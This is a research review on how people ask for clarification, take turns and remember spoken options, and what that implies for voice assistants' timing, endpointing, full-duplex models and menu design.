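In *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) argue that the rate of clarification requests, which at 3–6% of turns can look too low for a system to learn from, depends on the circumstances of the conversation and on which questions researchers count. Many researchers count "The red or the blue jacket?" as a clarification request but treat "Do I take the stairs up or down?" as an ordinary question. Benotti and Blackburn see no good reason for this distinction, because in both cases the listener needs more information to do what the speaker wants. The only difference is whether the missing information concerns something to look at or somewhere to go.

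One test counts a turn as a clarification request if it would sound odd after "OK". This wrongly excludes cases such as "OK. So you want me to go above the carpenter?", where "OK" may mean only that the listener heard the instruction. A revised test replaces "OK" with evidence that the listener succeeded at the level in question, such as hearing the instruction or carrying it out. "OK, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds odd, so the question is a clarification request about carrying out the instruction.

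They applied the test to 15 conversations of 400 to 1,500 turns each, in which one person guided another through a virtual building. The guide had a map, both could see the follower's view, and pressing a wrong button cost them money. Clarification requests made up 6.5% of turns according to their text and 6.8% according to their table. The two also differ on the share of requests that concerned the action to take (65% or 53%) and the share that concerned hearing (2% or 9%). In both, questions about what to do were the largest group, but they were only 2% of requests in the British corpus.

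Benotti and Blackburn suggest that people ask more when:

- they have a task to complete
- one person knows something the other needs
- a wrong interpretation quickly shows itself in the world
- the speaker can watch what the listener does
- the conversation is long enough to build up shared knowledge
- the listener cannot undo a mistake

They add that too much uncertainty can lead people to ask fewer questions, because they prefer to ask when they have a good guess to offer. The decision rule has no term for this effect, and under it more doubt is a stronger reason to ask. The claim and the rule are compatible if a confused listener expects a long or unhelpful answer, which makes asking more effort and less useful.

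These six conditions are hypotheses. Benotti and Blackburn compared four collections of dialogue that differ in several of the conditions at once, and their wider definition raises the count by itself. There is good support, though, for the general point that the count depends on the definition. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports 182 clarification questions in 100 conversations between people building things in the game Minecraft, or 3.1% of utterances. That figure excludes confirmation questions, which the researchers coded separately. The full set of 547 conversations had slightly more confirmation questions (999) than clarification questions (960), so including them would roughly double the rate. Although clarification questions were a small share of utterances, 77% of the 100 conversations contained at least one.

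### Asking as specifically as possible

For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) filmed informal conversations between family and friends in 12 languages from five continents, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem and left the speaker to fix it 2,053 times, or once every 1.4 minutes on average.

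Open requests ("Huh?"), targeted questions ("Who?") and explicit confirmations ("She had a boy?") occurred in all 12 languages and together accounted for 92% of cases on average. An open request is the easiest for the listener, at 3.7 written characters on average, compared with 10.4 for a targeted question and 13.0 for a confirmation. But it leaves more work for the speaker, who usually repeats the whole turn, whereas a confirmation usually needs only a "yes".

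Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people choose the most specific request they can, even though an open request such as "Huh?" would take the listener less effort. In their model, the chance that a request is open is 39% when nothing interferes. This rises to 78% if there was noise while the speaker was talking, and to 76% if voices overlapped or the listener was doing something else. It falls to 9% when the listener is querying an answer to a question, since the question has already narrowed down what the answer could be. If an open request fails to solve the problem, the chance that the next one is also open is 17%.

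A clarification request and its answer together are on average about as long as the turn they repair. This measure counts written characters, not the silences before and after the request, which may be much longer with an assistant than with a friend.

People are most likely to say "Huh?" when there is noise, such as the cook's running tap. They ask open questions then because they have usually missed most of the sentence. Her assistant doesn't have the same reason to ask one, since it missed only one syllable and can identify which one. An assistant that says "Could you repeat that?" twice in a row also does something people seldom do.

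The recordings show what listeners asked but not what they had heard, so Dingemanse and colleagues had to use noise and distraction as indirect signs of trouble. If a listener didn't ask for clarification, the recordings don't show whether she understood what was said, guessed it or missed it.

### What people do when experimenters remove words

Schlangen and Fernández (2007), in *Speaking through a noisy channel*, deliberately caused hearing problems. One person dictated 44 items over an audio link to another, who typed them. At random moments, a program replaced the speaker's voice with noise, removing about 10% of the speech. The items were strings of numbers, ordinary sentences, idioms, and idioms with one word changed, such as "All doors lead to Rome". Twelve pairs produced usable recordings, some with noise and some without.

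Listeners did not ask for clarification after 71% of the bursts of noise. They asked more often when the noise hid more speech, 18% of the time when they missed part of a word, 55% for a whole word and 63% for a whole phrase. They also asked after 30% of the bursts that hit the dictated text, but after only 1% of those that hit other talk. Schlangen and Fernández conclude that people first judge whether the missing material matters.

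The form of the question depended on how much the listener had missed. In one case the listener heard "Cris" and "had" but not the next words, so he repeated the beginning and drew out "had" for the speaker to complete. After the second attempt he asked "Word or verbs?" When little was missing, 61% of requests were statements or fragments with a rising tone, which can offer a guess, and 23% stopped at the gap, as the drawn-out "had" did. When a lot was missing, the shares were 28% and 57%. Requests that stopped at the gap had made up only 0.5% of the total in the British corpus.

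Listeners asked about numbers least, letting 78% of noise bursts pass without a question, even though context doesn't help them guess a missing digit. Schlangen and Fernández suggest that speakers expected trouble with numbers and took extra care from the start. Their measure of effort gives this little support, although it counts only repetition and would miss slower or clearer speech. Without noise, speakers said each word of a number string 1.23 times on average, compared with 1.30 times for ordinary sentences. Schlangen and Fernández also did not report how often listeners typed the items correctly. Some listeners may have typed the wrong number, so the low rate of questions is a poor argument for letting a voice assistant set a timer without checking a number it is unsure of.

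### Reading what a recogniser wrote

Listeners can hear when noise has hidden a word, but a speech recogniser often substitutes a wrong word, which is harder to notice. Skantze (2003), in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, tested how people cope with such errors. Eight users tried to find their way around a simulated campus, each with help from an operator who had a map but could not see where the user was. The operator could not hear the user and instead read the recogniser's output on a screen, which showed less certain words in paler grey. The operator replied aloud through a device that distorted the voice.

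The recogniser was poor even for its time, with a word error rate of about 42%, but the pairs still completed 80% of the 40 tasks within the ten-minute limit. The operators rejected most of the incorrect output and seldom accepted a wrong interpretation. When they could not understand an utterance at all, they continued with the directions, said that they had not understood, or asked a question about the task, such as "Do you see a wooden house in front of you?" They used these three responses roughly equally often.

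The third response, a question about the task, worked best. After it, operators failed to understand the user's next utterance significantly less often than usual. After the other two responses, they did no better than average. "Do you see a wooden house?" is about the user's surroundings and not about what the user said, so it isn't strictly a clarification request. But it recovers the information the operator needed without the user having to know that anything went wrong.

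How often an operator admits not understanding may matter as much as the speed of recovery. Users rated how well they had done, and Skantze looked for what predicted the ratings. Ratings were lower when the task took longer and when the operator admitted more often to not understanding. The number of actual failures to understand had no separate effect. In interviews, users generally said the operator had almost always understood them, which was far from true.

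The operators chose their own responses, so they may have asked about the task when they already had a good idea of where the user was, and said they didn't understand when the output was too poor to interpret. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the situation rather than the question. Skantze partly addresses this problem for the ratings. Continuing with the directions didn't help operators understand the next utterance either, but it didn't lower the ratings, which suggests that users were annoyed by the admission itself. He presents the experiment as a source of ideas for controlled tests.

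A question about the task can also fail. Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer, but a short answer gives the recogniser little to work with. *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, a chapter of Skantze's thesis, includes an exchange from the same experiment in which an operator asked whether there was a brick building on the user's right. The user said yes, but the recogniser wrote "what heard". The operator asked again, the user gave the same answer, and the recogniser wrote "what has". The operator then asked what else the user could see, which invited a longer answer.

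### Which missing words people ask about

Columbia University researchers tested which missing words make people ask for clarification. They took English sentences from acted conversations held through a speech translation system and replaced the misrecognised words with "XXX". Three online workers read each sentence and chose whether to continue the conversation or ask about the missing words.

In an early analysis of 475 sentences, Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg, in *Clarification Questions with Feedback*, found that workers continued without asking 60% of the time. They asked a targeted question 30% of the time, made an open request 7% of the time and asked for confirmation 3% of the time. The choice depended on the kind of word they thought was missing:

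| Kind of word the worker thought was missing | Continued without asking | Asked a targeted question |
|---|---|---|
| Name or place | 23% | 68% |
| Noun | 27% | 58% |
| Verb | 62% | 30% |
| Preposition | 85% | 8% |

This is sensible, because people can often work out a missing verb or preposition but rarely a noun. The workers guessed 48% of the missing verbs correctly, many of them common ones such as "do", but only 10% of the nouns. All three workers continued after "how long have the villagers XXX on the farm for", but asked targeted questions, including "Close the what?", after "make sure you close the XXX behind the vehicle".

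*Modelling Human Clarification Strategies* (Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg, 2013) compared gaps of different lengths in 925 sentences. Workers asked questions about 38% of single missing words and 48% of longer gaps. But only 62% of their questions about longer gaps were targeted, compared with 76% for single words, which fits the noise experiment and the recordings from 12 languages.

Workers often disagreed. When a single word was missing, all three made the same choice between asking and continuing in 39% of cases, compared with about 29% if they had chosen at random in the same overall proportions. A program trained on features such as the kind of word missing predicted a worker's choice correctly 73% of the time, while always predicting "continue" was correct 59% of the time. The program was only slightly better than the simplest guess at predicting a targeted question (75% compared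 with 72%). Workers clearly tended to ask about names and nouns, but they didn't share a single policy that a designer could copy sentence by sentence.

Targeted questions can be based on a wrong guess about the missing word. Given "XXX signs on the road are very important", one worker asked "what type of signs?", assuming that the missing word was an adjective. The word was "having", so the speaker would have had to correct the question before answering it. An open request avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a guess about the missing word.

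### From people to machines

How often people ask for clarification is the least useful of these findings for voice assistants, because it varies with the setting, the definition of a request and how much the listener heard. An assistant that hears worse than a person and can send money or delete files has reason to ask more often than people do in casual conversation. People's preference for specific questions is a safer guide, because it appears in everyday talk, in telephone bookings, across 12 languages, and in experiments that degrade the input. Specific questions also save effort when a machine asks them.

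A listener can only ask a specific question if they know where the problem is. In two of the three sets of experiments, noise or "XXX" marked the place. An assistant that has turned "thirteen" into "thirty" is left with an ordinary sentence in which nothing marks the error. Only Skantze's experiments made people find the errors themselves, and his operators had shaded words, a map and a known destination. Their success shows what is possible with poor recognition and good context, but an assistant that takes one-off commands on any subject has less context to check against.

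Schlangen and Fernández question whether Skantze's method elicits natural behaviour, because people have long experience of passing cars and bad telephone lines but none of reading garbled recogniser output. This matters less to a designer than to a linguist, since an assistant can still use an unnatural response if it recovers the information faster.

None of these experiments tests whether people tolerate clarification requests from a machine. Skantze's users knew that a person was helping them. His thesis chapter describes an earlier experiment by Amalberti and colleagues (1993), in which callers asked the same human agent for travel information over a distorted line. The experimenters told half of the callers that they were talking to a computer. The two groups spoke differently at first, and many of the differences faded in later sessions. But the callers who thought the agent was human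 were more cooperative in solving problems, and clarification requests depend on that kind of cooperation.

A machine's questions may also change how people judge what it does next. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people exchanged written messages with a language model, and some of its responses contained deliberate errors. Participants noticed the error in 40% of cases when the model had asked clarifying questions first, and in 50% when it had not. They also agreed with the faulty passage more often after questions (66%, compared with 57%). If the same happens with speech, a cook who has just answered "Thirteen or thirty?" may listen less carefully when the assistant announces the timer.

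## Experiments on timing, silence and interruption

People bring to voice assistants a sense of timing learned from talking to each other, and they answer each other very fast. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) measured the gap between yes-or-no questions and their answers in ten languages. The average was 208 milliseconds (ms), ranging from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, according to a summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* reports a median of zero for English, so half of the English answers began no later than the end of the question.

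*Expanded transition spaces* reports that in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, the average gap between question and answer was 750 ms and about half of all silences were longer than 900 ms. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 ms.

Most of these gaps are too short to plan an answer in. Meyer (2023) explains in *Timing in Conversation* that people need 600 to 800 ms just to name a pictured object in a laboratory, so they must start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking. In a quiz experiment that Meyer describes, people answered about 300 ms sooner when the decisive clue came early in the question. An assistant that does nothing until it detects silence cannot prepare early in this way.

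Clarification requests come later than answers. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, found 222 of them in just over nine hours of video of English-speaking friends and relatives, and timed 169 that directly followed the problem. The most common gap was about 700 ms, compared with 300 ms for answers to yes-or-no questions. Open requests such as "What?" had a median gap of 787 ms, and more specific ones 633 ms.

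The recordings also show what people do with the extra time. Some are still working out what they heard. One man asked "Buy some what?" and then said "lemonade" himself before his friend could repeat it. Others give the speaker a chance to fix the problem. When a Monopoly player told his friend "You have the thing I need" and got no reply, he added "Over there" and finally "The reds". A listener may also raise her eyebrows, which can be enough to make the speaker explain.

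So an assistant that takes 700 ms to ask a clarifying question is no slower than a friend. It could also use that time as people do, to check the recipe or let the cook correct herself.

### What a silence suggests

People can infer an answer from a long silence. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, describe a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers himself: "Probably not." In the research they review, gaps of 700 ms or more are associated with refusals and other unwelcome responses.

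Listeners judge the same words differently depending on the silence before them. In an experiment reported in *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence* (2011), speakers of English, Italian and Japanese heard telephone conversations in which the reply to a request or an opinion came after 0, 600 or 1,200 ms of silence. Speakers of all three languages rated the person replying as less willing when the silence was longer.

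Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No… How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, looked for this expectation in electrical recordings of the brain. Their 32 participants heard 120 requests, offers and similar proposals from Dutch telephone calls, each followed by "yes" or "no" after 300 or 1,000 ms. After 300 ms, "no" produced a stronger N400 than "yes". The N400 is a brain response that grows when a word doesn't fit what the listener expects. After 1,000 ms the difference was gone, which suggests that listeners no longer expected a "yes".

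These experiments used human voices, and few people would interpret a voice assistant's silence as reluctance to set a kitchen timer. A cook who gets no reply is more likely to wonder whether the assistant heard her. If she repeats the command just as the assistant starts to ask about it, their speech overlaps and the recogniser gets a worse recording.

### Deciding that someone has finished

The simplest form of endpointing works by timing silence:

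1. A voice activity detector labels each short slice of sound as speech or non-speech.
2. When speech stops, a timer starts. If speech resumes, the timer resets.
3. When the timer reaches a threshold, the system treats the turn as finished.
4. The system then prepares its reply and starts to speak.

On every turn, the user waits for the whole silence threshold plus the processing time. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a half-second threshold for a cascaded system. That threshold would cut off a cook who says "Set a timer for", looks at the packet for a second and then says "thirteen minutes". A threshold of 1.5 seconds would let her finish, but would add a second to every exchange, including those in which nobody pauses.

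People often pause when speaking to assistants. *Enhanced end-of-turn detection for speech to a personal assistant* describes two collections with a combined total of more than 12,000 mid-utterance pauses. Pauses were longer and twice as frequent when people chose their own words instead of following keyword prompts. A system that replied after any 100 ms silence would have interrupted at every one of them. When a classifier also used features of the speech just before the silence, the interruption rate fell to 20%.

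Clarification makes a slow endpointer more costly, because a single question adds two waits and two spoken turns. Suppose, with invented timings, that the assistant asks the cook about her number:

| What the question adds | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The assistant asks "Thirteen or thirty?" | 1.2 |
| The cook takes a moment to respond | 0.3 |
| She says "Thirteen" | 0.6 |
| The assistant detects that she has finished and processes the answer | 1.3 |
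| Total | 3.4 |

The table leaves out the wait before the question because she would have waited about as long for the chime. Adding half a second to the silence threshold makes a plain command take half a second longer and a command that needs a question take a full second longer.

### Weighing the wait against the interruption

In *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, Raux and Eskenazi (2009) replaced the fixed threshold with the same kind of decision as whether to ask a question. Their model has six states. The user has the floor in one and the system has it in another. Neither has it in two states and both have it in the other two, with each pair distinguished by who had the floor before. A user who pauses mid-sentence still has the floor, because the model defines the floor by who intends or is obliged to speak.

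The system cannot observe that intention, so it estimates the probability *F* that the user has finished. Let *C* be the cost of cutting in on someone who hasn't finished, *G* the cost of each millisecond of unnecessary waiting, and *t* the length of the silence so far. Speaking has an expected cost of (1 − *F*)*C*, and waiting costs *FGt*. The system speaks once

*FGt* > (1 − *F*)*C*

*F* rises as the silence continues, because most pauses within a turn are short. If *f* is the probability that the user had finished, judged when the silence began, and *s* is the share of mid-turn pauses that last at least *t*, Bayes' rule gives

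*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*s*)

Raux and Eskenazi set *C* to 5,000 and *G* to 1 in their live test. With those values and an assumed average mid-turn pause of 400 ms, the system would wait about 0.28 seconds after "Set a timer for thirteen minutes" if it was 90% sure at the start of the silence that the cook had finished. It would wait almost a second after "Set a timer for" if it was 30% sure.

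The model can also end a turn before the detector registers any pause. Waiting then carries a fixed penalty, set to 500 in the live test, so the system replies once the estimated probability that the user has finished exceeds 91%. This helps after a confirmation question, since a user who has just said "yes" is probably done. In tests on recorded calls, the system ended 30–40% of turns this way. The most informative cue was whether the words so far looked like a complete utterance for that point in the dialogue.

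A ten-day test on a telephone service for public bus times in a North American city compared the new model, used on 171 calls, with a fixed threshold of 555 ms, used on 148. Average latency was 193 ms lower with the new model. The rate of cut-ins was also 1.5% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. On recorded calls, when both methods cut in 5% of the time, the new model's waits were 40% shorter. *An Incremental Turn-Taking Model with Active System Barge-in for Spoken Dialog Systems*, by Zhao, Black and Eskenazi, describes a later model that can also interrupt a user deliberately. It reduced false cut-ins by 37.1%.

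Raux and Eskenazi chose their penalties by hand and did not report whether callers were happier or more successful. They showed that the delay can vary from turn to turn, which favours questions with predictable answers. "Did you say thirteen?" takes longer to say than "Sorry?", but the system can recognise the end of a "yes" much sooner than the end of a repeated command.

### How long people will wait

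Experiments disagree about how long a delay users will accept. The master's thesis *LLM-based voice assistants in vehicles* tested delays of 0.5 to 6 seconds with 28 people in a driving simulator, who talked to an assistant that a hidden person operated. Participants accepted delays of 0.5 to 1 second in every condition and mostly rejected those over 2 seconds, though they were more tolerant when the driving or the request was harder.

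In *The Importance of Timing*, Sogemeier, Forster and colleagues (2024) set the upper limit for delays at 5 seconds. Six experts rated an in-car assistant in a simulator, and they liked a delay of 1.5 seconds best and disagreed most about shorter ones. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that the experience in virtual reality got worse when delays exceeded 4 seconds. Gestures and spoken fillers made the agent seem faster, especially when delays were long. *What Are You Doing?* (2026) examines a related remedy, progress messages during long waits in cars.

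The thesis has the most useful evidence for everyday commands, because it varied both the delay and the difficulty of the task with ordinary participants. Six experts are too few to show that people prefer a slight delay, but their doubts about very fast replies are a reason not to assume that faster is always better. The limits also come from different measures, since some are based on whether people accept a delay and others on whether they are satisfied with it.

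McWilliams and Reimer analysed recordings of people driving on real roads while using four built-in voice systems and a mounted smartphone. Heart rate, skin conductance and time spent looking away from the road rose when drivers began to wait for a response, then gradually fell. McWilliams and Reimer suggest that drivers first anticipate the response and then disengage. If so, drivers may no longer be listening for a clarification request that comes after a long delay.

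None of these experiments compared waiting for an answer with waiting for a clarifying question. Users may accept a two-second wait before the right song plays but find the same wait irritating when the assistant then asks "Which version?"

### Talking over the question

Barge-in could shorten an exchange by letting the user answer before the question is over. The first obstacle is the assistant's own voice, which its microphone picks up along with the user's. Because the system knows what sound it is playing, echo cancellation can estimate how the loudspeaker and the room change that sound on its way to the microphone, and subtract the estimated echo. Some echo remains, so an answer spoken over a question is harder to recognise than the same answer spoken in silence.

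The system must then decide whether the remaining sound is an attempt to speak to it. A cough needs no response. An "mm-hm" is a backchannel, a short signal that the listener is following, so the assistant should keep talking. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) measures how long a system takes to stop talking, and treats a long time as good after a backchannel but bad after a real interruption. The distinction is harder to make after a confirmation question, since "mm-hm" may be the answer.

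Waiting for more words makes the decision safer but slower. The best of the 14 systems in *TurnBench* (2026) detected 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 ms. A short clarification question such as "Thirteen or thirty?" is nearly over by then. In *HiThink Turn* (2026), the system handled 98% of interruptions successfully, up from 89%, when it stopped waiting for a complete utterance and also acted on early signs of an interruption. Its average decision time fell from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds.

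Speech to someone else in the room also causes false alarms. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) reports that its model wrongly responded to 17% of such speech. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) studied recordings of people with voice agents and found that they adjusted how they talked because anything they said might set the agent off. A clarification question can therefore burden users beyond the seconds it takes, for example when a cook has to keep her family quiet until the assistant has finished asking.

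Early answers to a list are also hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you want the film, the audiobook or the soundtrack?" and the user says "That one" just after "audiobook". To interpret this, the system must track which word was playing when she spoke. He and colleagues found that with several current systems, audio often reaches the user's device faster than it plays, so the server may have sent the whole list when the user has heard only two items. If the system treats the whole list as heard, it may pick the soundtrack. The user also doesn't know what the third option was, so she may have chosen only the first acceptable one. Saying "audiobook" instead would make her choice clear, but she would still have chosen without hearing the third option.

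### Models that listen while they speak

Full-duplex models such as GPT-Live are meant to handle pauses, backchannels and interruptions themselves. Moshi, an open model from 2024, processes the user's audio and its own as two parallel streams, and its turn-taking emerges from predicting both. More recent designs often make turn-taking an explicit decision.

The system in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) works in 80 ms steps. At each step, a language model receives the newest slice of the user's audio and produces one item of output. While silent, it can only stay silent or start talking. While talking, it can produce the next piece of a word, insert a pause or end its turn. A second model turns this output into sound, about a quarter of a second behind the text. The computer must finish each step within 80 ms, even when nobody is speaking, or delays accumulate.

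This design has no silence threshold, but faster answers still come with more interruptions during pauses. *D2* (2026) tested the same model with steps of different lengths. With 80 ms steps, it answered after 0.52 seconds on average but stayed quiet through only 21% of artificial pauses. With 1,040 ms steps, it answered after 1.38 seconds on average and stayed quiet through 62%.

Commercial systems show the same pattern. Roy, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFDB*, took 9,350 samples from real conversations in ten languages spoken in India and played one speaker's side to seven voice systems. To test patience, they used turns of at least eight seconds containing a pause of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They also tested whether a system kept talking to a minimum during turns of 15 seconds or more in which the human listener had given a backchannel. These are the results for Indian English:

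| | Waited through pauses | Did not take over during long turns | Average delay before replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listener | 100% | 100% | 0.27 s |
| GPT-Live | 64% | 43% | 0.28 s |
| PersonaPlex | 90% | 63% | 0.36 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 100% | 99% | 1.34 s |
| Moshi | 57% | 3% | 1.48 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 99% | 1.75 s |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 99% | 99% | 2.46 s |

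Across all languages, systems that replied in under a second waited through at most about 90% of the pauses, and those that waited through more than 99% took at least 1.1 seconds to reply. PersonaPlex, an open model, came closest to both replying quickly and waiting through pauses. Some of the researchers who created the test also built PersonaPlex, but the scoring was automatic and used the same rules for every system.

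The split may arise partly because some systems described as full-duplex still depend on conventional voice activity detection. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 as full-duplex, but *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) ran all three with their default voice activity detection, which it did not do for GPT-Live. A system that waits for a fixed length of silence would be slow and patient, as Gemini and Grok were.

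The exact delays are less reliable than the pattern. GPT-Live's audio stream leaves out silent frames, so joining the pieces together places later speech too early in the recording. He and colleagues rebuilt the timeline to correct this. Roy and colleagues don't describe such a correction, so the delays they report for GPT-Live may be too short. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the widely used Full-Duplex-Bench records a delay of zero when a response starts before the user's turn ends, so a system can lower its average delay by responding early.

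Network delay can make a system's timing seem better than it is. He and colleagues scored GPT-Live's timing at 86% based on what a user would hear, but at 56% after subtracting about 1.5 seconds of network delay. Some replies probably started too early at the server but reached the listener after the pause had ended. If so, a faster connection would expose more interruptions.

Handling interruptions by the user is a separate skill. In the Indian tests, every commercial system responded to at least 99% of scripted interruptions, with GPT-Live the fastest. These tests counted a response if the system spoke for more than a second after the interruption began, and rated the content separately. *JoyAI-Talker* used a different benchmark, which measured whether systems responded appropriately, so its results aren't directly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Live did so for 77% of interruptions and Moshi for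 50%.

### Whether faster turns make questions cheap

In the cook's case, cutting the assistant's final delay from 1.34 seconds to 0.28 (the difference between Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live in the table) shortens the added exchange from 3.4 seconds to 2.4. The question, her answer and the pause before it take up nearly 90% of the remaining time. If the assistant is 75% sure of the number and always understands the answer, the question is worth asking when a mistake would waste at least 9.5 seconds, down from about 14.

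The gain disappears if the faster assistant often cuts off the answer. For example, if it still misunderstands the user 15% of the time after asking, and the slower assistant does so 5% of the time, then by the basic rule the faster one should ask only when a mistake would waste at least about 24 seconds, and the slower one when it would waste at least about 17. These error rates are invented, but answers to clarification requests are often easy to cut off by mistake, because people pause between the groups of digits in a telephone number or while spelling a name.

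Quick turn-taking doesn't guarantee that a system understands what it hears. In *InteractionBench*, the turn-based cascade had the second-lowest timing score of seven systems but the highest score on spoken tasks, 38 out of 50. Among the six full-duplex systems, those with better timing also tended to do better on the tasks, but six systems are too few to show that one skill leads to the other. The benchmark also tested whether systems kept track of what the user had and hadn't said. In one example, the system is asked which shop to go to when nobody has named one, and a system that invents a shop misses the chance to ask. Commercial systems passed 67–88% of these checks, while the open full-duplex models passed only 14–35%.

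Full-duplex models could save more time by letting users answer in the middle of a question, which would shorten both the spoken question and the wait after it. Until the models detect such answers faster, designers can vary the wait to suit the question, with almost none after "Did you say thirteen?" and a second or more after "How do you spell that?"

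## Experiments on remembering spoken options and hearing short questions

A fast assistant can still ask a question that is hard to answer. Suppose the cook says "Call Peter" and has four Peters in her contacts. The assistant reads out each name once, in an order she didn't choose, and she has to ask for the list again if she wants to check the first name after hearing the last. A chapter on designing spoken interfaces, published by InformIT, describes audio as serial and non-persistent, and as an extra strain on memory and attention.

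Spoken options strain a listener's memory more when she has to compare them. If she is waiting for one name, such as Peter Novak, she can ignore the others and answer when she hears it. If she is choosing between three flights, she has to remember the time and price of the first while she listens to the third. Wolters, Georgila and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems*, explain the difference with a model of working memory, the short-term store in which people keep information while they use it. In this model, listeners silently repeat the options to themselves to remember them. The same mental process coordinates the repetition and compares the options, so people perform worse when the comparison is difficult.

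### From memory span to menu length

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that adults can hold about four items in working memory when they cannot rehearse or group them. George Miller's older and better-known figure from 1956, "seven, plus or minus two", is close to the usual digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once.

Designers have often used such figures to limit the number of menu options, but their limits differ. Wolters and colleagues found guidelines that recommended two, four and seven options. *Spoken Dialogue Interfaces for Older* (2012) describes a maximum of three, which Mary Zajicek proposed for older users based on existing guidelines and cognitive psychology.

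A digit span doesn't convert into a number of menu options. A digit-span test requires people to repeat every item, whereas a caller choosing from a menu needs only the option that fits, which would allow a longer list. But digits are short and familiar, and people taking the test don't have to think about them. "The 7:40 with a change in Leeds" takes longer to repeat silently than "seven", and the listener also has to decide whether it is better than the 8:15. Wolters and colleagues therefore gave their participants a reading-span test, in which people process sentences while remembering items.

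*The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review of research on speech interfaces, reports an experiment by Le Bigot and colleagues in which people recalled telephone-menu options significantly less well when there were five or more. This fits Cowan's estimate. But callers don't need to remember the other options once they have found the right one, so a menu can be easy to use even if it is too long to memorise.

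### Why short menus can be harder

In *A comparison of broad versus deep auditory menu structures*, Commarford, Lewis and colleagues (2008) tested the common advice to limit telephone menus to five items, which is meant to protect people with low working-memory capacity. Participants took a working-memory test and then did a series of e-mail tasks by voice. Some used a broad system, with long menus and few levels, and others used a deep system, with the same functions split into shorter menus across more levels. Users of the broad system performed better and were more satisfied, and its advantage was larger among people with low working-memory capacity.

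Commarford and colleagues argue that a deep menu structure demands more of working memory than a long menu does, because at each level the caller has to guess which heading covers what she wants and remember how she got there. Wolters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Huguenard and others found a similar trade-off. Shorter menus helped callers at each step, but the conversation became longer and callers forgot what they had heard earlier, which cancelled out the benefit.

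In *Effects of Prompt Style when Navigating through Structured Data*, Neeley, Mortati and colleagues (2001) had 60 people search by telephone through either a broad or a deep set of categories. The system either listed the choices immediately, asked an open-ended question with the list as a fallback, or asked an open-ended question with no fallback. The effect of the prompt depended on whether the categories were broad or deep, so a wording that works in one menu may not suit another.

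### One, two or four options

Wolters and colleagues varied the number of options directly. Their results cover 24 younger adults, with an average age of 22, and 24 older adults aged 52 to 84. They excluded two other older people who could not complete the reading-span test. Each participant booked nine health appointments by voice, each with a different version of the system. The versions offered one, two or four options at a time and confirmed each choice explicitly, implicitly or not at all. A hidden person interpreted what the participants said, and a synthetic voice replied. After each booking, participants spent about five minutes on a questionnaire and then tried to recall who they were seeing, when and where.

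Offering fewer options didn't help. Younger participants booked the right kind of professional 94% of the time and older ones 91%, and nobody in either group booked a time when they were busy. Average recall was 6.4 out of 7 for younger participants and 6.3 for older ones. Neither the number of options nor the kind of confirmation made a significant difference to recall, even among people with low reading spans. Satisfaction didn't depend on the design either. What changed was the length of the conversation, given here as the median number of turns by both sides:

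| Design | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| One option at a time (yes or no) | 17 | 17 |
| Two options | 11 | 14 |
| Four options | 9 | 12 |
| Explicit confirmation | 17 | 22 |
| Implicit confirmation | 9 | 11 |
| No confirmation | 9 | 12.5 |

Older people's conversations were longer partly because they greeted the system and said goodbye. Bost and Moore later confirmed in *An Analysis of Older Users' Interactions with Spoken Dialogue Systems* that politeness was one of the main causes.

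However, turns vary in length. A question that names four health professionals takes much longer to say than one that names only the occupational therapist, but each counts as one turn. Going from two options to four saved only two turns, so it may have saved little time.

The task also required little memory. Participants knew which professional to ask for and had a written schedule of their free times in front of them, so they only had to listen for a match, not weigh one appointment against another. A person did the listening, so the experiment left out the main advantage of yes-or-no questions and explicit confirmations, which is that they help a speech recogniser. Wolters and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage could outweigh the extra turns when recognition is poor.

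### Clarifying a search by voice

Menus list what a service can do, whereas a clarification request lists what the user might have meant. Bahrami (2018), in *Query Clarification in Voice Search*, a master's thesis advised by Johannes Kiesel, tested such lists on an Amazon Alexa device. In one task, the participant wanted to make a cocktail called a B-52 and asked "How to do a B-52?" The name also belongs to an American bomber. Bahrami counts seven ways of responding and names six:

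- answer for one meaning without asking
- suggest one meaning and ask the user to verify it
- list three meanings briefly
- list three meanings with longer explanations
- list five meanings
- list three broad categories

Fourteen people each completed 13 tasks. After each task, they said whether the system had answered their question, behaved as expected, been easy to understand and been pleasant to use. Nine participants were proficient in English and five were intermediate, and Bahrami concludes that designers should take fluency into account. Someone listening in a second language has to work out the words of one option while the next is playing, so they may struggle to follow a list that suits a fluent listener.

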